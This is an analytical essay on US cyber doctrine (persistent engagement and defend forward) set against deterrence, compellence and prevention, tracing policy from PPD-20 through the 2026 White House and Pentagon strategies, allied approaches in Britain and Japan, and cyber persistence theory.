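# Persistent Engagement and Defend Forward: US Cyber Doctrine as an Alternative to Deterrence, and Whether It Describes the Sabotage of AI Projects

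## Deterrence, prevention and continuous operations: the terms and US policy before 2018

Persistent engagement is the doctrine that United States Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks, should work against foreign hackers continuously instead of waiting for them to attack. Cyber Command announced it in 2018. That year the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration began calling the Department of War in 2025) adopted a companion strategy, defend forward, which calls for disrupting malicious cyber activity at or near its source, including activity below the level of armed conflict. The scholars who developed the theory behind persistent engagement argue that deterrence, the basis of US nuclear strategy, cannot protect networks against thefts and disruptions that fall short of an armed attack. Other scholars think deterrence is more effective than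 this, or that the new doctrine is a form of deterrence. Since 2025 the debate has also applied to artificial intelligence, because some strategists have proposed that rival states restrain each other's AI projects through the prospect of sabotage.

Much of the disagreement turns on a handful of words that everyday speech treats as near-synonyms.

### Deterrence and its neighbours

To deter someone is to persuade them not to act by making them believe they would lose more than they would gain. The political scientist Joseph Nye defines deterrence in roughly this way in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017). There are two classical ways to deter someone.

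Deterrence by punishment means threatening to retaliate if the opponent acts. The retaliation need not be a cyberattack. The White House made this kind of threat in 2011, when it reserved the right to answer hostile acts in cyberspace with "all necessary means", including military force.

Deterrence by denial means convincing the opponent that the act would fail. A power company that keeps spare transformers deters by denial if would-be attackers know about the spares and conclude that a blackout would be too short to be worth the trouble. The company does not need to know who the attackers are, which is a considerable advantage when intruders are anonymous.

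Compellence is the use of threats or limited force to make an opponent stop or undo something. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, chose the word because English had no good opposite for "deterrence". He illustrates the difference with two drivers. One deters others from using a road by parking across it and waiting, which leaves them to decide whether to collide. The other wants the parked car gone, and has to drive at it so fast that he can no longer stop in time. Compellence therefore needs a deadline, and the compeller usually has to start hurting the other side and continue until it gives way. A state would be practising compellence if it knocked a rival's banks offline day after day and offered to stop once the rival lifted its sanctions.

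Schelling argues that deterring an opponent from *continuing* something is much like compellence, because the opponent must be made to change its behaviour. His examples, which predate the internet, include harassment, subversive activity and "electronic disturbance". Most of what governments complain about in cyberspace is already going on, so a threat meant to end Chinese theft or Russian meddling is closer to compellence than to deterrence, even if officials call it deterrence, and is likely to be harder to make work.

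Preemption and prevention do not depend on persuading the adversary. Preemption means striking first because an enemy's attack looks imminent, for example by shutting down the servers from which a rival is about to attack a power grid. Prevention means using force or sabotage now against a danger expected later. The standard cyber example is Stuxnet, malicious code that came to light in 2010 after destroying more than 1,000 Iranian centrifuges and delaying Iran's uranium enrichment. Observers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. It counts as prevention because the danger of Iran using a nuclear weapon was still years off.

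The RAND Corporation's 2006 study *Striking First* distinguishes preemption from prevention by what the attacker has to know. Preemption requires judging whether an enemy attack is inevitable and close, while prevention requires predicting the adversary's future capabilities and intentions, which is easy to get wrong. Prevention also conflicts with deterrence. As Schelling points out, an enemy who believes that an attack is coming anyway has more reason to do what one hoped to deter, and to do it sooner.

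### What a deterrent threat needs

Threatening to punish an attacker depends on knowing who it is. Deputy Secretary of Defense William Lynn complained in 2010 that computer viruses, unlike missiles, generally do not come with a return address. After hackers stole 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, many blamed Russia, but in 2015 the Justice Department identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. Nye, who describes the case, still thinks that attribution (working out who did it) is a matter of degree and often good enough. The attacker knows what it did and cannot be sure how good the other side's forensics are.

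The two sides also need a line they can both recognise. In Schelling's cases, the preparations often mark that line, as when a trip-wire marks the ground it protects. Networks have few such markers. International law permits self-defence against an armed attack, and governments accept that a cyber operation could do enough harm to count as one. But nobody has settled where the armed-attack threshold lies, and a commander of Cyber Command told the Senate at his confirmation hearing that there was no international consensus even on what counts as a use of force. Below the armed-attack threshold, offences differ by small degrees. Schelling describes how an opponent exploits such a gradient, starting with an intrusion too small to provoke a reaction and enlarging it little by little, so that no single step calls for the threatened response.

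The threatened response must also be believable. Threats of cyber retaliation are doubtful because the retaliating side may not know which of the enemy's assets it can reach, or for how long. The United States also has more to lose than most countries. Richard Clarke and Robert Knake argued in 2010 that its dependence on networks ought to deter the United States itself from starting a large exchange of cyberattacks.

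The last requirement is that the target must be able to stay safe by holding back. Schelling observes that the threat "One more step and I shoot" works only with the unspoken assurance that whoever stops will not be shot. Continuous operations make this requirement harder to meet. If Cyber Command disrupts a foreign hacking unit whether or not the unit holds back, the unit has no obvious reason to do so.

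Deterrence by denial works if an opponent expects an attack to be wasted effort, so the defender does not have to identify the attacker or set a threshold for retaliation. But Nye concedes that the military and intelligence agencies of a major power will get through most defences at least some of the time. He would add two other restraints, norms and entanglement, which means that the attacker shares the economic damage. People who define deterrence strictly do not count these as deterrence, but Nye regards the dispute as mainly semantic.

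### Espionage, disruption, sabotage, and the problem of access

An intruder in a network can spy, disrupt or sabotage, and each calls for a different response. Espionage copies information. Disruption temporarily interrupts a service, as when floods of junk traffic interfered with Estonia's internet access for several weeks in 2007. Sabotage damages machines, data or a project. The Shamoon virus of 2012, which many blamed on Iran, destroyed some 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. According to Nye, most serious intrusions are espionage.

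American officials built their rules on a similar distinction. *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, a secret directive that President Barack Obama signed in 2012, defines "cyber collection" as intrusion for intelligence, with the intent to remain undetected, and a "cyber effect" as the manipulation, disruption, denial, degradation or destruction of systems or the information on them. The distinction is harder to apply in practice, because the directive's definition of collection includes gathering information "that can be used for future operations", and because a defender who finds foreign code often cannot tell whether it was put there for spying or sabotage.

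Spies and saboteurs both depend on access, an established ability to enter and act in a target's network. Access is slow to get and does not transfer from one target to another. In a 2018 commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Borghard and Lonergan of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point contrast this with a strategic bomber, which can hit any number of nearly interchangeable targets. A cyberattack on a dam or an air-defence system typically needs its own way in and a custom-made tool. In a crisis, an agency may therefore not have access to the target that its government wants to hit.

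Attackers can also lose access by using it. Once operators break something, the network's owner looks for the cause and may find the way in and close it. If the victim publishes the attacker's code, others can patch the same flaw, making the tool useless against them. Losing access also ends the intelligence it provided, which is why military commanders and intelligence officers disagree over whether to act at all.

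Cyber capabilities are hard to use for threats because revealing them can make them useless. A government can display a missile and still fire it the next day, but if it announces which of a rival's networks it has entered, the rival will shut it out. A threat to strike through a particular network therefore has to stay vague, which weakens it. Governments also have some incentive to use their access soon, because a routine software update can close it off before they have benefited from it.

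### How the United States ran cyber operations before 2018

Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), issued in 2012, governed US cyber operations for most of the six years before the new doctrine. The White House's *Fact Sheet on Presidential Policy Directive 20* (2013) first officially confirmed to the public that the classified directive existed, but gave little detail. Edward Snowden's leaks made the text public later that year.

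Under PPD-20, any cyber operation, including spying, needed the president's specific approval if the agency's head judged it reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". The definition was broad, covering loss of life, significant damage to property, serious harm to foreign policy or the economy, and "significant responsive actions against the United States". A cautious official could cite the last of these to refer many proposals to the president, since an operation that hurt Russia or China enough to be worth conducting might well provoke a response.

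Questions the departments could not settle went first to an interagency working group and then, if they still disagreed, to committees of deputies and of cabinet-level principals. Participants had to weigh the intelligence they might gain or lose, the risk of retaliation, the stability of the internet, and whether the operation would help establish unwelcome norms. Unless an exception applied, they also had to obtain the consent of the countries where the effects would occur. Defensive operations in other people's networks were normally reserved for cases where ordinary network defence and law enforcement would be insufficient or too slow. In an emergency, the secretary of defense could act without waiting for the president, but only to stop an imminent threat or ongoing attack by limited, non-lethal means.

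One passage deals with "persistent malicious cyber activity", the problem that Cyber Command later built its doctrine around. It limits agencies to the minimum action required, under criteria that the president approved, and in a manner unlikely to have significant consequences.

The United States still prepared for offensive operations. The same directive ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to draw up a plan of systems against which the country should keep offensive capabilities ready. Its cyber forces also grew quickly. Schneider (2019), in *Persistent Engagement*, counts 133 new cyber mission teams, which the Defense Department kept mostly in what she calls a "reserve and deter posture". In 2014, Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel promised restraint in any operation outside government networks and urged other countries to do the same. The government responded to incidents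 between 2011 and 2015 mostly with economic, diplomatic and legal measures. For example, the Justice Department charged five Chinese military hackers in May 2014, and in April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing the government to freeze the property of people behind significant malicious cyber activity.

President Donald Trump rescinded PPD-20 in 2018, as an administration official confirmed in CyberScoop's *PPD-20 elimination opens arguments over how U.S. should conduct offensive hacking operations*.

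### Sony, the Office of Personnel Management and the 2016 election

By then critics had a list of cases in which, as they saw it, restraint had failed.

In 2014 North Korean hackers damaged machines and data at Sony Pictures over a film that their government thought disrespectful of its leader. The US government blamed North Korea and imposed sanctions in January 2015. But officials at first avoided explaining how they knew, and many technical experts did not believe them. The doubts faded only after a press leak suggested that American spies had already been inside North Korean networks, which compromised an intelligence source.

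Chinese hackers broke into the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human-resources agency, and took sensitive data about government employees. It is hard to see what credible threat could have prevented this espionage, because a government cannot easily forbid others to do what it does every day itself. PPD-20 stated that the United States had "mature capabilities and effective processes" for collecting intelligence in the same way.

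In 2016 WikiLeaks released embarrassing emails that Russian intelligence agencies had allegedly stolen from the Democratic Party's presidential campaign. Obama expelled 35 Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions that December, after the election. The operation had killed nobody and broken no machinery, and it was unclear in advance which American threat, if any, applied to it.

Senator Angus King complained at a 2015 hearing that the country was in a cyber war "with our hands tied behind our back" and that nobody would build a destroyer without guns. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, replied that a response to a cyberattack need not be a cyberattack. Richard Harknett, a political scientist who had spent 2016 as scholar in residence at Cyber Command, made a more radical criticism in a July 2017 interview with C4ISRNET. He argued that deterrence succeeds when nothing happens, but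 something is always happening in cyberspace, so the strategy could not work there even if officials executed it well. He thought it had made matters worse, because the United States "sat back" while others grew more aggressive and learned that they could.

The three cases support King better than they support Harknett. In each, at least one requirement for a deterrent threat was missing or weak. Washington had drawn no clear line against stealing a party's emails and had no credible threat against the theft of personnel files. The cases are some evidence that American deterrence was poor, but they don't show whether better deterrence would also have failed. Nye grants that the Sony attack and the 2016 leaks could count as failures of deterrence, but he describes them as low-threshold attacks with modest effects on national security, and nobody had used a cyberattack to black out large parts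 of the country. Deterrence may be the reason, though it is always difficult to show why something did not happen.

Cyber Command's remedy was to stop waiting, but even sympathetic readers disagreed about what kind of strategy this was. Schneider read the 2018 vision as a repudiation of the deterrence-based strategies that preceded it. A column in the Taipei Times (2019) held that the doctrine was meant both to disrupt attacks and to reinforce deterrence by raising adversaries' costs. A state that disrupts a rival every day could be deterring it, attacking it preventively, or doing a third thing. One way to tell is to ask what the rival could do to end the disruption. If the operations would stop once the rival held back, they are a form of coercion, and since they have already begun, they look more like compellence than deterrence. If they would continue regardless, because the aim is to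 leave the rival less capable of some future harm, they look preventive. But the operators might have no demand to make and no particular future danger in mind, and only want to keep the rival off balance for as long as the rivalry lasts.

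## What US doctrine has said since 2018

American officials have never settled whether they are practicing deterrence or an alternative to it. Since 2018 they have told the military, in strategies, statutes and testimony, to disrupt foreign hackers routinely, and they have usually promised that this will also deter. They seldom tell a rival what it must do for the disruption to stop.

### The two documents of 2018

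Cyber Command published its doctrine, *Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority*, in the spring of 2018. The Command Vision, as most people call it, argued that adversaries were weakening the United States through a steady run of operations, each too small to justify a military response, and that American forces should be just as active.

Cyber Command expected persistent engagement to work in three ways. An adversary that has to protect its own servers has fewer people left to attack others, an effect the 2018 Command Vision describes as "tactical friction and strategic costs". American operators working in foreign networks also learn what an adversary is planning and which tools it uses, so defenders at home can prepare. And hackers who suspect they are being watched may become more cautious.

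Some of this would work whatever the adversary's leaders thought, since nobody can attack from a server that is down. But continuous action was also meant to deter aggression and make it clearer which behaviour was acceptable. Schneider was right that the doctrine abandoned the old posture of keeping forces in reserve behind a threat, but deterrence was still one of its intended results.

The Command Vision listed two main risks. The first was that adversaries would accuse the United States of militarising cyberspace. The second, which was still true eight years later, was that the command had few skilled operators and a lot of work for them.

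The Department of Defense followed in September with a public summary of its new cyber strategy. In it, the department promised to "defend forward to disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source" and to concentrate on China and Russia. The mechanism is mostly interception, in which American forces look outward and stop a threat before it reaches its target. Yet the department put this under the heading of both competing and deterring, and it undertook to preempt, defeat or deter attacks on critical infrastructure, treating the three as much the same task.

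General Paul Nakasone, who led Cyber Command from 2018 to 2024, distinguished defend forward from persistent engagement in a 2019 interview with the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, although people often treat the terms as synonyms. He divided persistent engagement into two halves, enabling and acting. Enabling means giving intelligence to those who can use it, such as the FBI or the owners of power grids. Acting means operating outside American networks, and he identified this half with defend forward. Defend forward, the Pentagon's strategy, therefore covers where US forces should meet an adversary, while persistent engagement, Cyber Command's doctrine, adds that they should do so continuously and share what they find. A hunt forward mission, in which an American team searches a partner's networks at the partner's invitation, belongs to both halves because the team meets the intruder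 abroad and brings home samples of the intruder's code.

### Who may give the order

Neither document would have changed much if every operation had still needed committee review under PPD-20. In August 2018, President Trump replaced that directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which is classified. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in a 2020 speech that it allows the president to delegate well-defined authorities to the secretary of defense for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. The president approves a type of mission in advance, and the secretary can then approve individual operations without returning to the White House. John Bolton, the national security adviser, told reporters that "our hands are not tied" as they had been under Obama, which was more or less what Senator King had asked for in 2015. The publicly known parts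 of NSPM-13 cover who may approve operations and give no argument for why those operations should succeed.

Congress removed a second obstacle the same month, in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019. Under American law, a covert action needs a written finding by the president and a report to the intelligence committees, but "traditional military activities" are exempt. Lawyers had disagreed over whether a secret cyber operation far from any battlefield qualified for the exemption. The act declared that clandestine military operations in cyberspace qualify, even short of hostilities and in countries where no fighting is going on. The Pentagon must still notify the armed services committees of sensitive operations within 48 hours. *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026) reports that Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary who has run the Pentagon's cyber policy under Trump's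 second administration, still dates the department's posture from this change.

Congress listed deterring hostilities among the purposes of clandestine operations. Another section of the act made it national policy to use every instrument of power, including offensive cyber capabilities, to deter serious cyberattacks if possible and respond to them when necessary.

A further provision comes closer than any of the strategies to specifying when disruption should end. If the president and the secretary of defense find that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of attacks on the government or people of the United States, including attempts to influence elections, they may order Cyber Command to take proportional action in foreign cyberspace to "disrupt, defeat, and deter" it. The other side could end the operations by stopping its campaign,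 so the provision authorises something close to compellence. But it only permits these operations, and the general authority for clandestine operations contains no such condition, so a rival that refrained from such a campaign would still have little reason to feel safe.

### Putting deterrence back in: 2020 to 2023

Nakasone and his adviser Michael Sulmeyer explained the doctrine to a wider public in *How to Compete in Cyberspace*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2020. They began with a hunt forward mission to Montenegro in 2019. They argued that a single operation is unlikely to defeat an adversary, so US forces have to compete on a recurring basis and make it harder for the adversary to advance its goals over time. This is a theory of attrition, in which US forces can succeed by gradually frustrating a campaign, even if nobody in Moscow or Beijing decides to give up. In response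 to worries about escalation, they said that the command plans with that risk in mind and that inaction carries risks too, such as Chinese espionage continuing unabated. Both points are fair, but they are assurances by the man in charge, and the article gives readers no way to check them.

By then a congressional commission had gone the other way. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created in the 2019 act, published its report in March 2020 and called its strategy "layered cyber deterrence". Senator King was one of its two chairmen. The commissioners proposed three layers:

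- The United States would shape behaviour by working with allies to strengthen norms.
- It would deny benefits by making networks and the economy more resilient, so that attacks gained less.
- It would impose costs by keeping the ability and the will to retaliate.

In its 2020 report, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission put defend forward in the third layer of its strategy, which was to impose costs on adversaries. The commission wanted to extend defend forward from the military to the rest of the government, so that sanctions, prosecutions and diplomacy would also be used to confront adversaries early. It also asked for clearer public signals about what the United States would do and why.

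This changes the purpose of defend forward, though the operation on the network could look identical. Nakasone and Sulmeyer would be content if a Russian unit kept trying and kept failing. For the commissioners, the operation should also convince Moscow that another attempt would do Russia more harm than good, so they cared about signalling, which Nakasone and Sulmeyer discussed less.

The Biden administration kept most of this doctrine. In the National Defense Strategy of October 2022, the Pentagon relied on "integrated deterrence", which combines all of a country's instruments and those of its allies, and on "campaigning". It defined campaigning as a sequence of logically linked military activities that advance particular priorities over time. The term covers exercises and patrols as well as hacking, so the continuous cyber operations that Cyber Command was already conducting became one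 instance of how the whole department meant to behave in peacetime.

In September 2023, the department published a summary of its 2023 cyber strategy. The summary kept defend forward and credited it with disrupting malicious activity before it could affect the American homeland. Drawing on five years of operations and the war in Ukraine, it also concluded that cyber capabilities held in reserve or used in isolation have little deterrent effect, and that they deter only in combination with other instruments of national power. This conclusion concedes a point to critics of the old posture, but it also contradicts the stronger claim that deterrence does not fit cyberspace at all. Of the public documents since 2018, the summary states most clearly what the department thought cyber operations could and could not do for deterrence.

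### The White House strategy of March 2026

On 6 March 2026 the White House released *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*. Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations count four pages of substance in it, about a seventh of the length of Biden's 2023 national strategy.

The first of the six pillars in the 2026 cyber strategy is "Shape Adversary Behavior", and the others cover regulation, federal networks, critical infrastructure, emerging technology and the workforce. Under the first, the White House (2026) promises to deploy "the full suite" of the government's defensive and offensive cyber operations and to give companies incentives to find and disrupt adversary networks. Help Net Security's *No more soft play, President Trump warns in new cyber strategy* (2026) reports that the administration also plans to pursue hackers and spies, sanction foreign entities and respond beyond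 cyberspace, and that the president warns of consequences for acting against American interests. Smith (2026), in *Trump Cyber Strategy Outlines Offensive Posture, Federal Network Security Push*, summarises the first pillar as disrupting hostile networks and deterring attacks on American systems, so the strategy still includes deterrence.

The White House also promised to stop threats before they reach American networks, which is the same idea as defend forward. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that Biden's 2023 strategy had a pillar on disruption as well, and that the difference is mostly in the confrontational tone. That seems right for government operations but less so for companies.

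When the strategy came out, nobody outside the government could be sure what it meant by unleashing the private sector. Davis Wright Tremaine considered two readings. The administration might want companies to "hack back" at intruders, which may break cybercrime laws and expose the companies to more attacks. Or it might only want technology companies to expand their existing work helping the Justice Department take down botnets, the networks of hijacked computers that criminals use. A memorandum in August partly answered the question. The administration moved to let vetted American companies conduct operations against foreign cybercriminal groups with the government's approval, according to Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*. The administration's own account, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *National Cyber Director Selected* (2026), describes federal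 oversight and also names criminal networks as the target.

This goes further than helping with botnets but is not a general licence to hack back. The companies carry out operations themselves, but the government approves the operations, and the targets are criminals, not foreign states. That boundary may be hard to keep, because some governments shelter or hire criminal hackers. A foreign intelligence service that finds an intruder in its contractor's network also may not know or care that the intruder works for a company. Defense One raises the more practical question of how the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments will divide the work and avoid interfering with each other's operations.

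Most of the strategy still lacked detail. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Has a Cyber Strategy. Does It Have a Plan?* calls it an early signal of direction. Axios' *Trump administration drops first cybersecurity strategy of second term* (2026) reports that in March the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the White House, was drafting a more detailed action plan for each pillar. *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes much of the implementation plan as classified. The office then lost its director, Sean Cairncross. In November Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to succeed him. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, reports that the director of national intelligence would run the office in the meantime,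 in addition to his intelligence and AI duties.

### Coercion or direct force

The political scientist Erica Lonergan, who wrote the 2018 commentary on access with Shawn Lonergan under her earlier name, Borghard, reads the March text as mixing a coercive aim with a logic of direct force. The distinction goes back to Schelling, who contrasted making an enemy give you something with taking it. Coercion tries to influence the enemy's choice, while direct force, which he called brute force, removes it. To stop a gang of hackers, a state could coerce them by threatening something worse than they gain, or use direct force by wiping their servers.

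The wording of the first pillar supports her. Shaping an adversary's behaviour means influencing their choices, and the president's warning about consequences has the same aim. But most of what the White House says it will do is disrupt and dismantle, which would succeed or fail regardless of what the adversary chose. Disruption can also deter. A gang that keeps losing its servers may eventually decide that the business isn't worth it, which would be deterrence by denial. But there has to be a reason to expect this effect, and the published text doesn't give one.

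The two logics also have different practical requirements. Coercion requires the adversary to learn what the United States wants, who is hurting it and how to make the hurting stop, and secrecy hinders all three. Taking capabilities away benefits from secrecy and doesn't require the adversary to learn anything, but the United States has to destroy infrastructure faster than the other side can replace it. That is difficult because servers are cheap and operators with good access are expensive. Sutton said in September 2026 that demand for cyber operations far exceeded what her forces could supply, as Otto reports. If the March strategy is read as a call for direct force, it therefore looks harder to carry out than its tone suggests, at least against a state with China's resources.

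### The Pentagon strategy that did not appear

Katherine Sutton told a House committee on 21 April 2026 that her office was writing a Department of War cyber strategy, with an action plan, to put the White House's text into military terms. She appeared alongside General Joshua Rudd, the new head of Cyber Command. *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton Assistant Secretary of War for Cyber Policy* (Sutton, 2026) sets out three priorities: to integrate cyber operations with every other kind of warfare, to gain strategic advantage in cyberspace, and to organise the force better.

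The second of these continues the 2018 doctrine. Sutton wrote that the military must "operate every day" to defend the homeland, deny adversaries freedom of movement and shape the battlespace continuously, and that a purely defensive posture is no longer enough. According to The Record's *New Defense Department cyber strategy imminent, official says*, she described the goal at the hearing as strategic advantage "below the level of armed conflict". She used neither the phrase "persistent engagement" nor "defend forward" in setting out the priorities, but the idea resembles Nakasone's.

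Sutton also used the vocabulary of deterrence throughout. She said that her office wants capabilities fast enough to "deter and deny aggression", that using cyber operators more widely would signal American resolve, and that the whole effort is meant partly to deter war. Some of this concerns war with China, where few people think deterrence is obsolete. But she also speaks of signalling resolve when discussing everyday intrusions, so she cannot be limiting deterrence to war and relying only on competition in peacetime.

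The first priority is newer. In September she said that cyber forces were no longer just a "cyber-on-cyber tool" for countering other hackers, and that they could deny an enemy its data as American forces entered a physical fight. They could also give leaders an option short of armed conflict to try before bombs or missiles. Officials often cite the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Trump and others attributed power cuts during the raid to a cyberattack, although experts told CyberScoop that the physical attacks alone could explain them. Supporting a raid is not persistent engagement, though the same operators have to do both. The 2018 doctrine was about an endless contest between hackers, whereas an operation in support of a raid has a date and an objective and ends when the raid does.

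Sutton at first expected to finish the strategy over the summer. On 2 September Defense One, citing three unnamed people who knew about the plan, reported that the department would probably release it early the following week. Two of them warned that the date could change. The strategy would follow the three priorities, emphasise AI and move cyber operations further into routine military planning. A contractor's job advertisement described the action plan as having about nine initiatives and 34 lines of effort, but did not name them.

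The department does not appear to have published it. The expected release week passed, Otto's account of Sutton's speech on 22 September mentions no new strategy, and by early December there was no public report of a release. The department may have issued a classified version, as it did with earlier strategies months before their public summaries. Until a text appears, the 2023 summary remains the department's latest published cyber strategy, and readers have to piece together its current position from testimony and officials' comments to reporters.

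On 22 September Secretary Pete Hegseth told Cyber Command and the defence intelligence agencies to give priority to protecting the November midterm elections from foreign interference. The directive named no particular adversary, according to *Pentagon directs cyber, intelligence agencies to counter foreign election threats* (Oliverio, 2026). Rudd made no threat in his statement, which was carried by ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth Issues Memo to Counter Foreign Threats to Elections*. He said his organisations regularly counter foreign hackers, including those who mean to interfere with elections.

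The FBI published its own strategy on 9 September, with a first pillar on disrupting adversaries and imposing costs. Its cyber chief, Brett Leatherman, described a method that fits what Schelling called brute force. Agents arrest the hackers they can reach, and when they can't reach them, "we take their infrastructure, seize their funds, and dismantle their tools", as MeriTalk's *FBI Releases New Cyber Strategy* quotes him. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect American networks, published its strategy in October. It aims to remove the footholds foreign hackers already have in critical infrastructure and to keep essential services running under attack, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. CISA's plan is closer to denial, and it is the only one of these plans that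 would do much good even if every American operation abroad failed.

### Britain and Japan

Two allies have also authorised operations in other people's networks, and neither simply copied the American doctrine.

Britain's National Cyber Force, a joint organisation of the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence services, described how it works in *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* in April 2023. It operates daily, which resembles persistent engagement, but its approach centres on what it calls the doctrine of cognitive effect. Its operators try to change how adversaries behave by affecting what they perceive, for example by making them doubt their technology, their information or one another. A terrorist group that no longer trusts its phones will plan more slowly. The force accepts that the target may never realise that a cyber operation caused its trouble.

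That is an odd position in the American debate. The aim is to influence choices, as in coercion, but this requires no threat or demand, and the influence may work better if nobody knows about it. The position answers one of Lonergan's difficulties with the March text, because it gives a reason why secret disruption might change behaviour. It is also very hard for an outsider to verify, because a successful operation would leave nothing to see except some people behaving less effectively than they might have.

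Japan started from much tighter limits. Its constitution protects the secrecy of communications and restricts the use of force, and until recently its authorities could do little about an attacker's server abroad. In May 2025 parliament passed an active cyber defence law, which takes effect in stages up to 2027. The government may analyse certain communications data that crosses Japan's borders, but not the content of messages, and the police and the Self-Defense Forces may enter and disable servers that attackers are using. An independent commission must normally approve in advance, except in emergencies.

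Lawmakers based these powers on policing law. Officials can act only to stop a particular danger of serious harm, and they have no mandate to disrupt China's hackers indefinitely. The Japanese law resembles defend forward in where it lets officials operate, but it is closer to preemption in when it lets them act. A foreign hacking unit that didn't target Japan could expect Japan to leave it alone, but Washington has not offered anyone that assurance.

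### What the texts can prove

Official documents are good evidence of what US forces are authorized to do. Under the 2019 act, for example, clandestine cyber operations are traditional military activities, and officers can plan accordingly. The documents are weaker evidence of strategy. Officials write them partly to win money from Congress, reassure allies and settle arguments between departments, and a phrase such as "disrupt, defeat, and deter" includes a verb for each side. Officials are also sometimes careless. Sutton's statement of 21 April calls the White House strategy "forthcoming", more than six weeks after its release. It would therefore be unwise to build a theory on whether a given paragraph says "deter" or "deny".

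These statements are very weak evidence that the doctrine works. When the Pentagon reported in 2023 that defending forward had disrupted malicious activity, it was assessing its own performance from records that outsiders cannot see. The White House wrote in March that its six pillars would guide "measures for success", but it left the details for later and did not say what would count as failure.

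Sutton told Congress that China had shifted from espionage towards placing disruptive capabilities in American critical infrastructure, and that two groups of Chinese state-sponsored hackers, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, had persisted after being discovered. She described China's intentions as "undeterred". A believer in deterrence could take this as proof that eight years of defending forward have failed to deter China. A supporter of persistent engagement would reply that the doctrine was never meant to change China's intentions, and that without it China would be in more American networks.

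## The theoretical case that deterrence does not fit cyberspace

A supporter of persistent engagement can accept an undeterred China because cyber persistence theory holds that a state becomes secure in cyberspace by keeping the initiative, whatever its rivals intend. Harknett, the political scientist who spent 2016 at Cyber Command, developed the theory with Michael Fischerkeller, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses (a nonprofit that runs research centres for the federal government), and Emily Goldman, a strategist at Cyber Command. Their fullest statement of it is the 2022 book *Cyber Persistence Theory*.

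All three theorists were close to the command whose doctrine they defend. Fischerkeller and Harknett wrote the clearest short version of the argument, *Cyber Persistence Theory, Intelligence Contests and Strategic Competition* (2020), for a Cyber Command project on "supporting and maturing" persistent engagement. The argument may still be right, but agreement between the theorists and Cyber Command's officers is closer to one opinion than to two independent ones.

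### From interconnection to initiative

*The Search for Cyber Fundamentals* (Harknett and Goldman, 2016) examines what principle should organise military cyber operations. It lists six defining conditions and concludes that cyberspace is an "offense-persistent" environment. *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2017) uses this conclusion to criticise American policy, which then combined deterrence with an effort to establish norms. *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (Fischerkeller, 2017), a summary of that article, explains that a state that deters tries to avoid contact with the enemy's forces by threatening to use its own, but on a shared network the contact happens anyway.

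The 2020 version copies the form of a famous argument by Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international politics. Waltz began with anarchy, the absence of a world government. Under anarchy each state has to look after itself, and because power is uneven, states that want to survive must balance against stronger ones. Fischerkeller and Harknett replace each of Waltz's steps with one about networks:

1. Computer networks are interconnected.
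2. A state on those networks is therefore in constant contact with every other actor on them, friendly or hostile.
3. The technology is full of flaws, cheap to enter and always changing, and it holds a great deal worth taking. Somebody can always exploit something.
4. Each state must therefore assume that the sources of its power are exposed. Its only sensible course is to keep the initiative, by finding its own weaknesses before others do and by exploiting those of its adversaries.

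They call the last step an imperative because a state that ignores it, as they think the United States did before 2018, will lose ground.

Few people would dispute the first step, and the argument's proponents accept that a state could escape constant contact by disconnecting. It is easy to read too much into the second step, because being connected to a network is different from having access to it, and access takes a long time to get. A Chinese hacking unit is in constant contact with an American water company only in the sense that it can start trying to break in on any day. That is probably enough for the argument, which requires rivals to keep trying but not to succeed at will.

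The fourth step is the doubtful one. If flaws are everywhere, a state has good reason to find and fix its own, but it doesn't follow that it must also break into other people's networks. The theorists answer, as Cyber Command does, that work in foreign networks gives defenders at home early warning. That may be the best use of effort against some adversaries but not others. In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (2026), Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official now at Columbia University, and his colleague Jack Snyder draw the opposite lesson from the same premises. They argue that if constant contact comes from a lack of defensible borders, the natural response is to build some.

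Several critics accept the theorists' description of cyberspace but reject their policy recommendations. A reviewer for War on the Rocks thought the 2022 book was strong on structure but weak on policy. Healey wrote in *Triggering the New Forever War, in Cyberspace* (2018) that Cyber Command had diagnosed the state of cyber conflict accurately.

### Nuclear, conventional and cyber environments

The theorists support the fourth step by comparing three kinds of weapons. They argue that each creates its own strategic environment, and that a strategy which works in one can fail in another.

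Nuclear weapons left states with no adequate defence. A government that cannot stop the missiles can only persuade the enemy not to launch them, so its security depends on the enemy's decision. Harknett, in *How Strategy Must Align to Strategic Environments*, thinks that nuclear threats work more because the costs are "incontestable" than because they are large. No general can hope to avoid them by fighting well, and every leader can foresee the result.

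Conventional war is different because each side can hope to reduce its losses by fighting better. Harknett's example is the 1916 battle of Verdun, where commanders ordered another attack the next day despite enormous slaughter because it might succeed. In this environment, a state is secure if its forces suit the conditions of the time, which sometimes favour the attacker and sometimes the defender.

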